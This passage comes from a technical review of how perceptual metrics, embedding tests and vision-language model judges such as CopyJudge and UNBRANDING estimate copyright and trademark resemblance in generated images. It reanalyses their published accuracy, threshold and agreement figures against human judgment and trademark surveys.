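*MONET* (2026), which presents a large dataset of captioned images, used SSCD to find near-duplicates that a simpler check had missed, and removed another 5.22 million images. SSCD also wrongly matched some pictures built on a shared template. A filter could make the same mistake with two unrelated posters that use the same stock layout.

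CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, so its similarity score mostly follows meaning. The caption "a running shoe on a track" fits both a famous company's shoe and a plain one, and CLIP may well give the two pictures a high similarity. It can capture a brand that captions often name. But it is less likely to learn the exact angle of a stripe, because captions rarely mention it, even though that angle may affect whether shoppers are confused.

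| Method | What it learned from | How it would probably treat a new picture of a striped shoe |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Choices between distorted patches | Large distance from a branded photograph if the shoe is in a different position |
| DreamSim | Choices between generated pictures of the same kind of thing | Small distance if shape, color and pose are close |
| SSCD | Edited versions of the same picture | No match, because it is not an edited copy |
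| CLIP | Pictures and captions | Similar to most running shoes |

### Refitting LPIPS to people's own rankings

If general ratings are a poor guide to a particular task, an operator could collect ratings for that task. *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 20 people. Each person used an image generator to reproduce ten target pictures, revising the prompt over ten attempts per target, and then ranked the attempts from most to least like the target. The researchers kept LPIPS's network fixed and refitted only the weights that combine its layers, so that attempts people had ranked higher would score as closer to the target.

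They measured the result with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of *n* items:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If a person ranks four pictures A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, D, B, C, the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 6, which gives *ρ* = 0.4.

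Refitting raised the correlation with people's rankings from 0.432 to 0.524. A stricter measure of agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.68, although Trinh and colleagues give it as 0.55 in their discussion of limitations. Squaring the correlations suggests that the original metric accounted for about 19% of the variation in people's ranks and the refitted one for about 27%. This is a real gain from a small amount of data, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the new weights work on unfamiliar images.

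The metric is called personalized, but it used one set of weights for everyone, so someone who cares most about color and someone who cares most about shape get the same score for the same picture. A filter that estimates the share of people who would be confused needs to predict how much people differ, which a single average cannot do.

### Three embeddings give three answers

Researchers have also used embeddings to compare whole collections of pictures. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a statistical test of whether two collections come from the same creative process. Let *x* and *x*′ be two different human artworks, and *y* and *y*′ two different generated ones. The test uses the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

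MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

The function *k* measures how close two embeddings are:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2*σ*²)

The similarity *k* equals 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The constant *σ*, which controls how quickly *k* falls, is the median distance between the pictures being compared. If *k* averages 0.6 among the human works, 0.7 among the generated ones and 0.5 between the groups, then MMD² = 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If both groups come from the same process, the three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be near zero.

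To test whether the result could be due to chance, a program shuffles the pictures between the two groups 500 times and recalculates the statistic each time. If no shuffle produces a value as large as the original, the *p*-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

Mukherjee and Chang applied the test to human and generated art in ten styles. They repeated it with CLIP, DreamSim and the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion generates images. The table shows the MMD² for Stable Diffusion and the older Latent Diffusion, averaged across the styles.

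| Embedding | Human art and Stable Diffusion | Human art and Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.235 | 0.163 |
| DreamSim | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Stable Diffusion's compressed form | 0.047 | 0.018 |

With all three embeddings, every comparison between the collections was statistically significant in every style, but the size of the difference depended on the embedding. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the lower DreamSim values help explain why people can barely distinguish generated art from human art (about 58% accuracy in an earlier study).

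The numbers are not enough to support that explanation. The program sets *σ* separately for each embedding, so 0.145 in one and 0.235 in another are not on the same scale. Processing also affects the values. In their main analysis, the researchers first compressed CLIP's embeddings to 64 numbers per picture, and the average for human art and Stable Diffusion was 0.837. A court or an operator could not use a fixed value of MMD² as a standard without also specifying the embedding and every processing step.

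They also describe *k* as a "formal proxy for the Ordinary Observer". But the test could reliably distinguish human art from Stable Diffusion's with six or seven pictures from each group, while people do little better than guessing on single pictures. A measure that detects differences most people miss isn't a proxy for what an ordinary person sees, though it may be useful evidence about how a generator works.

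The test describes a generator's usual behavior, so it can't replace an output filter. If one picture in 1,000 copied a painting and the rest were new, the copy would hardly change the averages. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a separate search for close matches. In their own search, they compared 2,500 pictures from each generator with human art using three methods, including LPIPS. They flagged a generated picture if it was closer to a human work than 99% of human works are to their nearest neighbor in the same style.

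LPIPS flagged six pictures, all from Latent Diffusion. It matched five of them to the same religious scene by the Renaissance painter Correggio. These five shared the painting's warm colors and soft texture but showed different subjects, and the sixth was a similar false alarm. Copyright doesn't protect a warm palette, so a lawyer would exclude this kind of likeness before comparing the works.

### Surveys and metrics point by point

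The table compares a trademark survey that uses a control group with a typical perceptual metric.

| | Survey | Perceptual metric |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who makes or backs this product? | For LPIPS and DreamSim, which of two pictures is more like a third? |
| Who answers | Likely buyers | A formula fitted to earlier answers from online workers |
| Context | An advertisement, package or product page | The two pictures alone |
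| Control | A second group sees the item without the disputed feature | None, unless the operator adds one |
| Result | The net share of people confused, with a margin of error | A distance |
| Cost per picture | Roughly $200 in pay for 400 people | Well under a cent, once the metric exists |
| What counts as an error | An estimate far from the true share, through chance or poor design | Choosing the alternative that raters did not choose |

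Surveying 400 people about one picture would cost roughly $200, or 50 cents per person. This assumes a three-minute questionnaire and the average pay of the DreamSim raters, which was $10 an hour. Recruiting runners and designing a good control would add to this, and a survey for a court costs far more. Fu and colleagues paid $4,779.64 in total for the judgments behind DreamSim, or about one cent each. For the same money, an operator could run surveys on only about 24 pictures.

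An operator can add a control to a metric fairly easily. If the striped shoe has a distance of 0.30 from the famous company's shoe, and 0.38 after an image editor removes the stripes, the stripes account for the 0.08 difference. This helps to show which feature causes the likeness, but not whether the stripes would mislead 2% or 20% of shoppers.

A metric can rank pictures almost perfectly and still give an operator a useless threshold, which is easy to overlook when reading benchmark results (see the last row of the table). Suppose raters think shoe A is more like the original than shoe B, and a metric gives them distances of 0.30 and 0.31. The metric is correct on the benchmark because its ranking matches the raters'. But a filter that flags everything below 0.35 would flag both shoes, and it would be wrong about both if neither shoe confuses anyone.

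### The argument for replacing the survey

The case for using a metric anyway depends on three premises:

1. The smaller the distance between an output and a mark, the more alike people find them.
2. The more alike people find them, the more people are confused about who made or backs the product.
3. The same distance produces about the same amount of confusion for every mark.

If all three were true, an operator could run one series of surveys, find the distance at which net confusion reaches, say, 20%, and use that distance as the threshold for every brand.

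The first premise has the best support. DreamSim's results suggest that it holds when two pictures show the same kind of thing and people agree about them. A small logo in a large picture is a harder test. In an LPIPS layer with a 13 × 13 grid, a logo that fills one position would contribute about 1/169, or 0.6%, of the layer's average. In a real network, the logo also affects nearby positions somewhat, because each position draws on its surroundings, but its total contribution remains small.

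If the reference is a photograph of the famous company's shoe, one generated picture might be nearly identical but lack the logo, while another might show a different shoe in a different place, with the logo perfectly drawn on its side. LPIPS would give the first picture a much smaller distance from the reference, but shoppers might well be more confident that the company made the second shoe.

Developers can fix this by finding the logo, cropping the picture around it and comparing the crop with the registered mark. Cropping works less well for trade dress, such as the shape of a whole bottle, because there may be no separate part to crop.

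The second premise is probably true on average, since a shoe that looks nothing like the famous one will rarely confuse anyone, but parody is an exception. A good parody has to resemble its target for people to get the joke, so its distance from the target will usually be small. If the generator prints "Definitely Not The Real Ones" on the striped shoe, the text changes few pixels and barely changes the distance, but net confusion might fall from 20% to 5%.

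An operator can't simply exempt parodies, because some people think the imitated brand made or approved them, as 29% of respondents did in the Bad Spaniels survey. A learned perceptual metric doesn't measure this confusion, so it would give the same distance between the dog toy and the whiskey bottle if the figure had been 3%.

Confusion can also depend on beliefs that have little to do with appearance, such as the assumption in the Getty case that Stability had a license. A metric could show that the watermark resembled the real one, but it could not predict what users would infer from it.

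For copyright, the second premise would have to be that the more alike people find two works, the more protected expression one has taken from the other. The jeweled bee pins and the generated pictures that matched Correggio's colors are counterexamples, and a metric can't distinguish protected features from those that anyone is free to use.

The third premise seems to be the weakest. Suppose the striped shoe has a distance of 0.30 from the famous company's design, and another generated shoe has the same distance from a design by a small firm that few runners know. In Eveready surveys, which show respondents only the new shoe, net confusion might be 20% for the first shoe and 1% for the second. In a Squirt survey, which shows both products, confusion might be 15% for the second shoe. The right threshold therefore depends on the mark and on whether the operator wants to prevent confusion among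 people who see only the new shoe or among people who see both products.

Even without the question of fame, raw scores may not be comparable between pictures. Pizzi and colleagues point out that a search engine only has to put its results in the right order, while a copy detector needs one threshold that works for every picture. To help with this, they subtract a picture's typical similarity to unrelated images:

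*ŝ*(*q*, *r*) = *s*(*q*, *r*) − *β* × mean *s*(*q*, *b*)

Here *s*(*q*, *r*) is the similarity between the new picture *q* and the reference *r*. The pictures *b* are some of the closest matches to *q* in a large background collection, and *β* is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose a plain white shoe has a similarity of 0.80 to a protected design and an average similarity of 0.75 to the closest background shoes. An unusual shoe has a similarity of 0.70 to its reference but only 0.30 to the background. With *β* = 1, the adjusted scores are 0.05 and 0.40, so the unusual shoe now looks more suspicious.

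This is the closest equivalent in these metrics to a survey's control group, because it removes the likeness that any ordinary shoe would have. It may partly correct for marks in crowded fields, where many products look alike. But it can't correct for fame, because a picture of a shoe doesn't show how many people know the brand.

A more modest use of metrics treats each brand separately, which avoids the third premise. For one brand, an operator could survey 20 generated pictures at different distances, for about $4,000 in pay, and fit a curve that converts distance into net confusion. Doing the same for 200 brands would cost about $800,000. The operator should also survey several pictures at the same distance. If their net confusion is always around 20%, the curve is useful, but if it ranges from 5% to 35%, the metric is missing something that matters to shoppers, and no threshold will fix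 that.

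## Vision-language models as judges of resemblance

A vision-language model can name the features that two products share. If an operator asks it whether the striped shoe resembles any brand, it might answer that the slanted stripes look like a famous company's and that the rest of the shoe is ordinary. A perceptual metric might place the shoe at a distance of 0.30 from that company's shoe, but the number doesn't indicate which features the two share.

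This makes the judge easier to adapt than a metric. The operator can rewrite one sentence to change the question from how alike two shoes look to who shoppers would think made them. The instructions can also exclude features that anyone may use. The model can read the words "Definitely Not The Real Ones" on a parody. It can also mention a small logo, which, according to *AMCR*, a whole-picture score would dilute.

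But a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. A model that mentions the stripes may have relied on the shape of the sole. An operator can test this by editing out the stripes and asking again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the stripes.

### How CopyJudge compares two pictures

In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate the abstraction-filtration-comparison test from American copyright law. Their system takes a protected picture and a generated one and works in four stages:

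1. Abstraction: a model describes both pictures in words, including their composition, themes, colors, textures and any unusual elements.
2. Filtration: another model identifies the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as common patterns and material in the public domain, and lists what remains.
3. Debate: three models each give the pair a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence and a reason. Each then sees the other two models' answers and may change its own. The debate ends when the scores are close enough together, or after five rounds.
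4. Final judgment: one more model combines the scores and reasons into a final score, and the system flags the picture if that score exceeds a threshold.

For the photograph of the empty running shoe, the debating models should end up comparing mainly the tilt, the curve of the laces and the camera height. They receive the pictures as well as the lists, which matters because "streaming laces" could describe many different photographs.

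The models in the last two stages also receive example pairs that people have scored, three for each similarity level from 0 to 5. These examples show the models how human raters use the scale but don't teach them copyright law.

All three debaters are copies of GPT-4o, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be. If GPT-4o mistakes a common sports photography pose for an original one, all three copies will probably make the same mistake. In a test on 200 pairs, GPT-4o alone was right 73.7% of the time. Adding only the debate raised this to 75.0%. Adding only the example pairs raised it to 76.5%, as did adding only abstraction and filtration. The full system reached 78.5%.

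The debate and final judgment also take 75.6 of the 88.7 seconds the system needs for an average pair. A filter that compared each new picture with 200 protected works one after another would need almost five hours per picture. Newer models may be faster, but a filter would still need a quicker method, such as an embedding search, to find the few works worth comparing.

### What the comparison table shows

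Liu and colleagues compared CopyJudge with five methods that return a score without an explanation: LPIPS, SSCD, L2, RLCP and PDF-Emb. L2 measures the difference between pixels, RLCP combines a score for meaning with one for appearance, and PDF-Emb uses embeddings to predict how much of one picture another replicates.

The largest test, by Liu and colleagues, used 4,000 image pairs from D-Rep, a dataset that *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced. D-Rep has 40,000 pairs, each with an existing picture and one generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. People rated each pair from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication). Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement, although the raters had judged only replication.

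One of the other two tests covered ten cartoon characters, and the other covered ten artworks. For each character or artwork, the researchers picked one infringing and one harmless picture from each of three image generators, which gave 60 pictures per test.

The table gives accuracy and then F1, both in percent. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

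| Method | D-Rep | Cartoons | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 27.4 / 42.3 | 51.7 / 67.4 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| LPIPS | 26.9 / 42.3 | 56.7 / 68.3 | 66.7 / 67.7 |
| SSCD | 43.7 / 44.4 | 58.3 / 70.6 | 90.0 / 90.3 |
| RLCP | 27.0 / 42.2 | 50.0 / 66.7 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| PDF-Emb | 79.9 / 57.1 | 61.7 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 80.7 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7 / 51.0 | 91.7 / 90.9 | 93.3 / 92.9 |

Most of CopyJudge's apparent lead of almost 49 points over LPIPS on D-Rep comes from how the researchers chose the thresholds. If a share *p* of the pairs is infringing, a filter that flags every pair has an accuracy of *p*, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 26.8%, this gives an accuracy of 26.8% and an F1 of 42.3%, almost exactly the results for LPIPS. The results for L2 and RLCP are also very close to these values, so all three methods were flagging nearly every pair.

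This happened because Liu and colleagues gave each method the threshold with the highest F1. When a score contains little information, flagging everything tends to give the highest F1. Flagging a random half of the pairs would give a precision of about 27%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of only 35%. An operator who cared about accuracy would choose a much higher threshold for LPIPS. Even a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 73% of the time, only about 2.5 points below CopyJudge's accuracy.

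The same arithmetic gives the approximate recall and precision of the more informative methods on D-Rep:

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 27% | 100% | 27% |
| Flag nothing | 73% | 0% | undefined |
| SSCD | 44% | 84% | 30% |
| PDF-Emb | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| CopyJudge | 76% | 47% | 55% |

CopyJudge therefore missed more than half of the pairs that people had rated 4 or 5. It could still distinguish between pairs, since its F1 was well above the 42% that flagging every pair would score. PDF-Emb had the best score on every measure in the table except recall, where SSCD was higher, but it had an advantage on this test because it had trained on 36,000 other pairs from D-Rep.

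CopyJudge's results on the two small tests look much stronger. It missed 5 of the 30 infringing cartoons and 4 of the 30 infringing artworks, with no false alarms. PDF-Emb caught 29 of the infringing cartoons but also flagged 22 of the 30 harmless ones, which supports the claim that CopyJudge works better on unfamiliar material. On artworks, though, CopyJudge was only slightly more accurate than SSCD, classifying 56 of the 60 pictures correctly to SSCD's 54.

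With 60 pictures, a measured accuracy of 91.7% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 82% to 96%. That range assumes a random sample, but the researchers selected the pictures by hand and may have left out the doubtful cases that are hardest for a filter to classify.

### Old paintings and contradictory reasons

A more basic problem with the artwork test is that eight of its ten works, including the *Mona Lisa*, *The Starry Night* and *The Scream*, date from before 1910. Copying them doesn't infringe copyright in the United States, so a judge that filtered out public-domain material correctly should have flagged none of the 24 "infringing" pictures based on them. CopyJudge flagged 26 of the test's 30 "infringing" pictures. Only six of the 30 were based on the other two works, so at least 20 of the flagged pictures copied public-domain paintings.

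Its high score on artworks is therefore evidence both that it recognizes copies of famous paintings and that the filtration stage failed at one of its assigned tasks, even though GPT-4o surely has information about the *Mona Lisa*'s age. This is another reason for a filter to keep a separate record of what is protected.

Written reasons are useful because a reviewer can check each point in them, which isn't possible with a numerical distance alone. In one published example, CopyJudge compared a green, muscular fantasy warrior with a similar-looking superhero and gave a score of 0.37. It described green skin and muscles as a common trope and listed differences in clothing and weapons.

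In other examples, CopyJudge's scores differed sharply from people's. It gave two pictures of colorful streets a 4 out of 5, while people had given them a 1. Its own explanation supported a low score, because it described the shared scene as a common cultural one, which "diminishes the likelihood of copyright infringement". It also gave two pairs of portraits a 2 when people had given them a 5, and for one pair it described the sitters as different people. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to oversensitivity to composition and poor recognition of real individuals. Detecting likenesses of real people would require a different tool.

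High scores from embedding methods can also be hard to interpret. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compared PDF-Emb's scores with a measure of how much visual content one picture reuses from another. Among pairs with PDF-Emb's top score, that measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. A top score could mean near-total copying or a strong likeness with almost no reused detail, and an operator would have to look at the pictures to tell which.

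### Lookalikes that share a few features

A judge that works from named features may flag any picture that has enough of them. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), a team at Rutgers University tested seven models on 1,000 generated pictures, 200 for each of five characters. About half showed the character. The rest were lookalikes, which the team made by telling an image generator to draw something similar while avoiding the character.

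Nearly all the models had high recall and low precision. Claude 3.5 found every infringing picture when it received no examples, but its precision was almost the same as the share of infringing pictures in the test:

| Character | Share of pictures that infringed | Precision of Claude 3.5 without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Batman | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Iron Man | 0.44 | 0.43 |
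| Superman | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Super Mario | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A program that flagged every picture would have produced nearly the same column. Labeled examples helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o mini's precision on Spider-Man from 0.41 to 0.58, for instance. At least one figure in the study must be wrong, because GPT-4o's precision of 0.39 and recall of 1 for Batman would mean that it flagged about 260 pictures when there were only 200.

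The Rutgers team concluded that the models focus on single features, such as Mario's mustache or Iron Man's golden armor, and lack "holistic judgment". The high number of false alarms fits this conclusion, but the explanations the team collected are weak evidence for it. The team asked GPT-4o mini for "a plausible reason" why each picture violated the character's rights. Because this wording presupposes a violation, the model would probably have named some shared feature regardless of what led to its original answer.

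These models are now old, and newer ones may separate lookalikes better. The result is still hard to reconcile with CopyJudge's, which included no false alarms on 30 harmless cartoons. CopyJudge had a picture of the real character to compare against and used a tuned threshold, both of which may have helped. Its cartoons may also have been easier. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same lookalikes.

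*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), a study of safer prompts, used human evaluators because vision-language models raise too many false alarms and distance metrics miss some obvious copies.

### Judging the style of a story

Similar judges exist for text. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, which compares two stories using ideas from EU copyright law. Six of its evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. Four others check whether a similarity might be lawful because it is parody, pastiche, quotation or a stock element of a genre.

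Each evaluator divides its subject into five or six questions. For narrative voice, a language model compares features such as the point of view, how close the narrator is to the characters, and whether the narrator addresses the reader. It then weighs the answers and chooses one of five scores (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1). Point of view and closeness together count for about 45%, and addressing the reader for about 5%. Scharrenberg and Sun based these weights on legal and literary theory and did not fit them to court decisions.

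The evaluators for lawful uses are meant to distinguish uses such as parody from plain imitation, which distances can't do. A good parody of a novel should score high on both similarity and parody, so an operator can treat it differently from an imitation. This extra detail takes a lot of computation, since running all ten evaluators on one pair of texts requires 68 separate judgments by the model.

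To validate the system, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, and ran each pair five times with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Every evaluator came within 0.1 of the intended score in at least 92% of runs. But they also wrote the instructions and decided the correct scores. The result shows that the model could apply their definitions to clear examples, and Scharrenberg and Sun call it evidence of stability, "not of legal validity". No lawyers or ordinary readers rated the pairs.

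They then used PSALM to test whether a model could imitate a story without repeating its words. They trained a small Llama model on about 500 passages from Dutch literature written before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translations. When they prompted it with its training questions, it repeated the passages almost exactly. Its near-perfect style scores therefore add little, because a copied passage has the style of the original.

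The researchers then trained the model to forget some of the works. Exact copying of those works fell to zero, while scores for writing style and narrative voice fell to roughly 0.25 to 0.35. Before any of this training, the average style score had been 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. The researchers take the difference as a sign that the model retained some of the authors' style.

The prompts may explain part of that difference. The original model received general scenarios, while the later versions received questions that mentioned characters, settings and events from the source texts. A story written to fit such a question will resemble the source in some ways even if the model was never trained on it. Giving every version the same prompts would have separated resemblance the request required from resemblance the model added. Even then, a high style score wouldn't establish infringement,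 because copyright generally doesn't protect style itself.

### Recognizing brands in UNBRANDING

CopyJudge and PSALM need an original to compare with the output. Malarz and colleagues designed their brand judge to work from a single picture. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking receives a picture and must choose one of 13 labels, either one of the benchmark's twelve brands or "no brand". For *N* pictures meant to show brand *b*, the brand presence score is the share that the model labels correctly:

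*B* = (number of pictures labeled *b*) / *N*

The benchmark has 1,759 prompts. For each brand, about 50 prompts mention it by name, and up to 100 more only hint at it, as "German car" does for BMW. The researchers generated a picture from each candidate prompt and dropped the prompt if an automatic caption didn't mention the brand. Human reviewers then removed remaining mistakes. The scores therefore compare generators on prompts that tend to produce brands and don't measure how often ordinary requests produce them.

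| Generator | Puma | Nike | BMW | Audi | Average of 12 brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The average score rose by about half from the oldest generator to the newest Stable Diffusion model, but Audi's score hardly changed. The sportswear brands' scores rose most, perhaps because older generators couldn't draw a clean logo.

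Malarz and colleagues also compared vision-language models with conventional detectors. They trained a small detector for each brand on pictures in which people had marked logos, brand names and trade dress. The test set had 1,200 branded pictures and 1,200 unbranded ones:

| Judge | Accuracy | False alarms on unbranded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 90.80% | 21.28% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 90.80% | 19.40% |
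| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 89.49% | 33.33% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 84.01% | 55.64% |
| Trained detectors | 54.34% | 13.96% |

These results use the best of four prompts. The researchers credit their chosen model's success to its step-by-step reasoning, but a model half its size without that feature did just as well with this prompt. The larger model was slightly better on average across all four. The researchers also write that it had far fewer false alarms than the trained detectors, but their figures show that the detectors had fewer. The detectors' low accuracy must therefore come mainly from branded pictures that they missed or mislabeled.

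The accuracy and false alarm figures can't both have been calculated on the same 2,400 pictures. A false alarm rate of 21.28% on 1,200 unbranded pictures would mean about 255 errors, but an accuracy of 90.80% on all 2,400 means only about 221 errors in total. The figures for Gemma-3-4b would be consistent only if less than 29% of the pictures were unbranded. Perhaps the researchers calculated the two rates on different sets of pictures.

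For a filter, the false alarm rate matters more than the accuracy. If 950 of 1,000 shoe pictures are harmless, a rate of 21.28% would produce about 202 false alarms. Even if the judge caught all 50 harmful pictures, about four of every five flags would be wrong. Ordinary pictures might be easier to judge than the ones in this test, but an operator would have to measure that.

In the test with 99 BMW pictures, the judge still named the brand every time after the researchers erased the badges, so the badge wasn't necessary. But the test had no control cars, so it doesn't show that the grille was responsible. The list of labels contained only two other carmakers, Audi and Mercedes, and the judge may have chosen BMW partly because they fit worse. A better test would also change the grille in some pictures and include badgeless cars from companies outside the list.

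### Removing a brand without ruining the picture

Malarz and colleagues used the judge to test methods that try to make a generator forget a brand. They combined brand presence with a similarity score *S*, for which the same kind of model compares the new picture's content with the original's:

*U* = 0.5*S* + 0.5(1 − *B*)

The best result, 67%, came from a method called UCE on Stable Diffusion XL, but the brand still appeared in 32% of pictures. Telling FLUX.1-dev in the prompt to avoid the brand only reduced brand presence from 74.7% to 73.2%.

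The formula gives too high a score to methods that destroy the picture. One method removed every brand from Stable Diffusion XL's output but also reduced similarity to zero, and it still scored 50%. A generator that returned a blank page would get the same score. An operator should therefore look at *B* and *S* separately.

*LLM unbranding* (2026) extends the idea to chatbots, which may use a company's slogans or typical phrasing ("textual trade dress") when a generic answer would do. A judge would have to distinguish a company's own way of writing from language that its whole industry uses.

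### Recognizing a brand is not being confused

An operator can infer from the BMW label that the picture contains enough information to identify the brand, but not how many people would be confused. Suppose a company advertises car wax with a generated picture of a car with BMW's grille but no badge. Almost everyone might recognize the car, while only a few people might believe that BMW makes or endorses the wax. An operator who estimated confusion from recognition alone would then greatly overestimate it.

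Malarz and colleagues add to the problem by telling the model to act as an expert in brand recognition and to use cues such as silhouette and materials. Shoppers aren't experts and may only glance at an advertisement. A judge that names brands better than people do could therefore be worse at predicting what people would notice.

The judge can also miss a resemblance that would confuse customers. If the striped shoe copied a design by a small shoemaker outside the twelve brands, the correct label would be "no brand", even if that shoemaker's customers would mistake the shoe for the original. Adding labels would help only for brands the model knows.

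An operator could ask the model questions closer to those in a trademark survey. The operator could show it the finished advertisement and ask who makes the product, why it gave that answer, and whether any other company gave permission. The operator could then repeat the questions with the stripes edited out, as a survey does with its control group. The answers would be more relevant than a brand label, but the operator would still need real respondents to find out whether they were right.

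### Asking AI to apply the trademark factors

Another approach is to have a model work through the factors that trademark officials use. The International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents brand owners, commissioned FTI Consulting to study this. The resulting report, *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026), matches AI methods to the 13 DuPont factors, which the US trademark office uses to decide whether a new mark is too close to an existing one.

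A vision-language model could assess some of these factors for the striped shoe. It could compare the stripes, identify both products as running shoes, and recognize the older mark as famous. But a picture doesn't show where the shoe would be sold, how carefully its buyers choose, or whether anyone has actually been confused. In a registration case, the application lists the goods and the parties can submit evidence. An output filter would have to rely on assumptions about these factors or leave them out.

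INTA chose the DuPont factors "to gauge the capability and consistency of AI", but the public summary contains no test cases, sample sizes or consistency rates, and the full report costs non-members $650. The summary is mostly about how trademark offices could adopt AI, and recommends that AI assist examiners without replacing their judgment. INTA knew of no office with a fully integrated AI system for confusion analysis. INTA describes the study as neither for nor against AI, but *AI could improve confusion analysis in trademark examination* (Robertson, 2026) presents it as a call for offices to use more AI.

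Consistency is a weak measure of quality, because a model that found confusion in every pair would be perfectly consistent. Tushnet (2026), in *INTA report on AI and likely confusion analysis*, writes that a panelist at the launch event suggested AI might change how consistent the trademark office appears more than it changes outcomes, because there is no objective measure of which decisions are right or even consistent.

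There is also reason to expect these models to err toward false alarms. According to *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026), AI that lacks a human sense of context may predict too much confusion. It may also fail to distinguish marks in use from marks that exist only on the register, which would produce more false alarms. The lookalike test also suggests a tendency toward false alarms, although it concerned characters.

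Even a high rate of agreement with past decisions of the US Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which hears registration disputes, would not show that such a system could predict what shoppers believe. The Fashion Law's *Is Trademark Law Keeping Pace With Modern Brands?* reports that the law professor Thomas Reichert studied thousands of these decisions from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that they effectively depend on only two of thirteen factors, whether the marks are similar and whether the goods are related. An AI system could therefore match the Board's decisions while handling the other eleven factors badly.

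## How far automated classifiers agree with people

Developers usually check a classifier by asking people to judge some of the same outputs and counting how often the classifier agrees with them. High agreement can still mean little if almost any judge would have given the same answers, or if the people asked have little in common with the shoppers or listeners who will encounter the outputs.

### Measuring agreement

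Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. When one judge is a program and the other supplies the accepted answer, researchers usually call this share accuracy. Two judges who barely look at the pictures can agree often if one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose a shopper and a filter each look at 100 pictures of shoes and decide whether a famous company seems to have made them:

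| | Filter: yes | Filter: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shopper: no | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 pictures. But if the shopper had said yes to a random 10% and the filter to a random 15%, both would have said yes to 1.5% of the pictures and no to 76.5%, so they would have agreed on 78% by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

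Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the shoes, *κ* = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. The same formula gives a kappa of only about 0.35 for CopyJudge's 76% accuracy on its largest test.

Kappa suits yes-or-no answers. When people rate similarity on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. In its simplest form it is

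ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

where *B* is the variance between the pictures' true average ratings and *W* is the variance among different people's ratings of the same picture. If *B* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.0, the intraclass correlation is 0.6, so 60% of the variation comes from the pictures and the rest from the people. An ordinary correlation is perfect even if one judge's ratings are always a point higher than another's. Stricter versions of the intraclass correlation count that gap as disagreement, which is useful for a filter with a fixed threshold.

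### Checking the character detector

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (He et al.) used GPT-4V to detect the characters it counted, and checked that detector against human labels on 200 generated pictures, ten for each of 20 characters. Some requests named the character and others used descriptions or keywords, with and without safeguards. Six of the paper's authors labeled every picture independently, and the majority answer counted as correct.

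GPT-4V matched the majority on 165 pictures, an accuracy of 82.5%, with a kappa of 0.648. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

*p*ₑ = (0.825 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648) = 0.50

This is what one would expect if about half of the answers were yes. In everyday use, far fewer pictures would show a character. Suppose only 5% do, and the detector misclassifies 17.5% of pictures with a character and 17.5% of those without one. Its accuracy would still be 82.5%, but its kappa would fall to 0.26. A detector that labeled every picture as having no character would be 95% accurate, with a kappa of 0.

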